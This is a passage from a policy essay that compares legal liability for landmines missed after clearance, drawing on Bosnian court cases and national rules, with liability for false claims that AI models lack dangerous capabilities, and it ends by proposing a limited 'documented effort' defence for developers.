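Mozambique's rule gives operators the strongest reason to be careful, but it helps the victim only if the operator still exists and can pay. A foreign charity may have left the country years before anyone steps on a mine it missed.

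### A death near Vlasinje

A court in Bosnia and Herzegovina had to decide who was responsible for a missed mine. On 6 February 2000, a mine killed Mustafa Šahman near the village of Vlasinje, on land that the country's mine action centre, BHMAC, had certified as clear.

UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, had paid for the demining. According to the company UNIPAK Demining Pale, UNHCR had also organised the work, used its own teams and handled internal quality control. UNIPAK supplied dog teams, which worked under a UNHCR supervisor. BHMAC had accredited the dogs.

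Šahman's family sued all three. They argued that UNHCR and UNIPAK had failed to clear all the mines, and that BHMAC had been negligent in checking the land and issuing the certificate. UNHCR had immunity from civil claims. In April 2004 the court found against BHMAC and excluded the other two from the case. BHMAC appealed and lost in June 2007, more than seven years after the death. The court ordered it to pay 43,700 convertible marks (about €22,300), plus interest and legal costs of 13,264 marks.

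This resembles what UNMAS recommends, since a public authority answered for land it had accepted. But the family's case against BHMAC was that BHMAC's own check had been negligent. If BHMAC had inspected the land carefully and still missed the mine, the family might have received nothing. The agency that ran the search never had to defend that search in court.

The case also shows that a certifier can be held responsible for mistakes in a search that others carried out, as BHMAC was. That risk gives certifiers a good reason to inspect thoroughly, but also a reason to sign as few certificates as possible. An outside tester who signed a statement that an AI model lacked a dangerous capability might face the same choice.

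### Three children in Sarajevo

The guide's other Bosnian case was criminal. On 10 April 2000, a mine killed three children in the Debelo Brdo district of Sarajevo. Prosecutors charged the director of the Federal Mine Action Centre and the head of civil protection with failing to have the minefield marked urgently, an offence that carried one to twelve years in prison if it caused a death. Nobody was accused of wrongly declaring the land safe.

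The defendants said that the problem was too large to control and that people had stolen the signs they put up. The court acquitted both men because it had reasonable doubt about their guilt. The offence was failing to follow other rules, so the prosecution needed to show which rules they had broken. National standards made urgent marking the centre's job. But the centre had so few signs that it had borrowed some from UNHCR, the minefield maps it had received were only 60% reliable, and no international standard then explained how to place signs so that people would see them.

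Acquitting the two officials seems fair, since they lacked signs and good maps, but it did nothing for the families. The court said a civil claim was still possible, but apparently nobody brought one.

AI testing is now in a similar position to minefield marking in 2000. If people can be legally blamed only for departing from an agreed procedure, they can rarely be blamed where none exists. METR offered its elicitation guidelines only as an example, so a developer that ignored them would not have broken a recognised standard.

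### Fairness to deminers and to victims

The main advantage of the deminers' rule is that it makes people willing to release land. Without it, surveyors would have even more reason to mark too much land as dangerous, and officials might refuse to accept land that is ready. The rule also encourages operators to keep careful records, because they need them to prove what they did.

Producing complete records is easier than searching thoroughly for a dangerous capability. The operator's protection from blame depends on showing that it followed the rules, so it has little legal reason to do more, even if it suspects the rules are inadequate.

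Sean Moorhouse's *Land Release Liability* (2014) raises a different objection. According to GICHD's summary, the transfer of liability from operator to state "seems biased due to an inherent conflict of interest". Such a conflict could arise because the same authority may write the criteria, accredit the operator, check the work, accept the land and investigate the accident. If it finds that the operator followed the rules, the state is liable; if not, the authority has to explain why its own monitors approved the work. Lebanon's requirement for an independent investigation should reduce this problem, as long as the investigators don't depend on the authority for future work.

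Victims also need money whether or not anyone was at fault. GICHD warns that unclear liability can leave communities with "limited avenues for redress". The Šahman family had a strong case and still waited seven years. A better arrangement is for the state to accept general liability for mine accidents, so that victims don't have to prove negligence. This requires special legislation, and the 2011 guide cites France as a country that has it. Investigators can then concentrate on why the team missed the mine, since the victim's compensation no longer depends on the answer.

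### Who would answer for a false claim about a model

Several laws allow governments to punish an AI developer for misleading statements or poor testing. Fewer of them would compensate anyone who was harmed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating absence claims directly. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest, well-supported absence claim that proved wrong would therefore probably not violate it, much as a deminer who made all reasonable effort is not liable for a missed mine. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

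New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's penalties compensate victims.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One way to show that they comply is to sign the Code of Practice. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission could therefore act against a developer for poor testing before anyone is hurt, just as a demining authority can suspend an operator.

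US consumer protection law covers misleading marketing. The Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products before making them. An advertisement saying that a model cannot help hackers could therefore be unlawful if the company had never tested this. It is less clear whether this rule would cover a technical safety case that few customers read.

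The EU's new product liability rules go furthest on compensation. They cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. People injured by a product must show that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but they do not have to prove negligence. The rules do not cover a company's purely financial losses.

In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, when the news site Transformer described it in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That liability might not cover deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a power company, which is the kind of harm many absence claims are about.

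Otherwise, victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The 2011 guide explains how courts in common law countries, such as England and Canada, might treat a false clearance certificate, although its researchers found no published case about landmines. The court would ask whether a careful and competent organisation would have done the work differently, and whether that would have prevented the injury.

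A court would also have to decide who may claim damages. In the guide's example, a shepherd takes animals onto land because a certificate wrongly says it is clear, and is injured. The shepherd would almost certainly receive damages. A neighbouring landowner who puts up commercial buildings because a certificate wrongly says the access paths next door are clear would probably not recover the wasted money, because judges are reluctant to open the way to unlimited claims for financial loss.

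An electricity company whose systems an attacker shut down with an AI model's help would be in a weaker position than either of them in one respect. It probably would not have read the developer's safety case, so it could not claim to have relied on it. It would have to argue that releasing the model was itself negligent.

The developer, in turn, could blame the attacker. English courts have traditionally not held property owners liable for injuries caused by a criminal who had seized the property. The guide expects courts to treat injuries from mines differently once the owner is back in control and can warn visitors. By the same reasoning, a developer that runs a model on its own servers would find it harder to blame the attacker than one whose model people have downloaded. A developer would also struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable after writing a safety case about that kind of break-in.

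### Who pays for one break-in

Take the earlier claim that, until 30 September, version 2.1 of a model will not enable an untrained person with $10,000 to break into an electricity company's control systems. In August, an untrained person spends $3,000 on the model and breaks in. A town loses power for two days, which costs the company and its customers $40 million.

Investigators re-run the stored version and find that the developer's tests stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, while the attacker had let some run to 50 million. The lower limit came from the developer's written protocol, which its testers had followed exactly.

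The claim was false, because the attacker succeeded within its limits and before it expired. Who bears the $40 million depends on the rule:

| Rule | What decides the case | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The deminers' rule, if the state had approved the protocol and accepted the result | Whether the testers followed the protocol | The state |
| The deminers' rule, if nobody had accepted the result | Whether the testers followed the protocol | The company and its customers |
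| Negligence | Whether a careful developer would have tested differently and so prevented the break-in | The developer, if the answer is yes and the court allows claims for financial loss |
| Strict liability | Whether the model caused the break-in | The developer |

The negligence case would be fairly strong if the tests took place after March 2026. By then AISI had reported that models solved some hacking tasks only with the larger budget, and the extra computing was cheap. The company would still have to show that better tests would have made a difference, for instance by leading the developer to add safeguards or delay the release.

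Under strict liability, a company suing the developer over an attack would not have to prove that the developer's tests were poor. The developer could still dispute that its model caused the harm, perhaps by showing that the attacker would have succeeded just as easily with another model.

The rules also affect how much testing a developer does. Suppose that, before release, there is a 5% chance that the model has this ability and the tests have missed it, and that a miss will lead to one break-in costing $40 million. Raising the token limit would cost $200,000 and cut the chance to 2%, which lowers the expected loss by $1.2 million. A strictly liable developer would therefore pay for it, but one that only has to follow its protocol would have no legal reason to.

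A further round of tests might cost $2 million and cut the chance from 2% to 1%. This would lower the expected loss by only $400,000, so even the strictly liable developer would skip it. Strict liability can therefore lead to something like all reasonable effort, but the developer pays if that effort falls short.

This reasoning fails for very large harms. If a break-in could cost $400 billion and the developer could pay only $40 billion before going bankrupt, its financial incentive to prevent the break-in would reflect only a tenth of the harm. Compulsory insurance would help up to the insured amount. Beyond that, a government that wants more testing has to require it before release.

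### A defence for documented effort

AI developers might reasonably ask for the same protection as deminers. A developer that has set clear limits, tested the model by a recognised method and kept full records can argue that the law should not punish it for an ability it could not have found.

The best argument for such a defence is that it would encourage developers to be specific. A bounded claim is easy to prove false, and detailed test records show a claimant's lawyer what the testers failed to try. Without some protection, a cautious legal department might prefer a vague claim and sparse records. SB 53 already gives developers some protection from penalties for reasonable statements made in good faith.

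But the reasons for protecting deminers from blame apply poorly to AI developers. Deminers are protected because fear of blame makes them too suspicious, but developers already have a financial reason not to be suspicious enough. Fully protecting developers from blame would remove one of the few pressures on them to be more suspicious.

Deminers also follow criteria a public authority sets, whereas an AI developer often writes the standard, carries out the search and profits from the release. "All reasonable effort" could then mean whatever effort the developer found convenient.

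Above all, no state accepts an AI model the way a government accepts a cleared field. When a deminer's liability ends at handover, the victim can in principle turn to the state, but if an AI developer's liability ended at release, the victim might have nobody to turn to. Customers might accept some of the risk in their contracts, but the electricity company in the example never signed one. The 2011 guide explains that French law lets companies limit their liability under a contract but not for wrongs outside it.

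A narrower defence would be better. Documented effort could protect a developer from fines and punitive damages, but not from having to compensate victims. To use it, the developer would have to meet several conditions:

- Someone independent wrote or approved the test protocol.
- The developer set the limits of the claim and the pass mark before seeing any results.
- Outside testers could train the model and had enough time to do so.
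- The records include failed tests, disagreements and every method that raised the model's score.
- The developer reported the missed ability promptly once it knew.

The deminers' exceptions would still apply, so a developer that had been reckless or had wilfully ignored its own protocol would lose the protection.

In the example, the developer would fail the first condition because it wrote the protocol itself. If a regulator had approved the protocol and the other conditions were met, the developer would escape a fine but still owe the $40 million. This would separate compensation from blame, as the French law on mine accidents does, except that the developer would pay instead of the taxpayer. It seems right for the developer to pay, because it earns more when more people use its model, while a demining charity earns nothing extra when a family ploughs a cleared field.

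The hardest case is a developer that gives its model away. It may earn little from the release, and strict liability for every later misuse could stop developers from publishing useful and mostly harmless models. One compromise would be to limit strict liability to the few severe harms that the developer is expected to test for, and to cases where the user did no more than a stated amount of further training.

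People who retrain a downloaded model should bear some responsibility for what they add. The Kyiv Post article makes a similar point about Ukrainian farmers who clear their own land with uncertified homemade machines. If someone is later hurt on that land, the article's author expects claims against both the farmer and the state that allowed the work.

A government could also take on the role that the state has in demining. It would review a developer's protocol, formally accept the absence claim, and take responsibility if the claim proves false. To do this, it would need expert staff, the power to reject claims, and a lot of money, since one false claim about a model could cost far more than the €22,300 awarded to the Šahman family.
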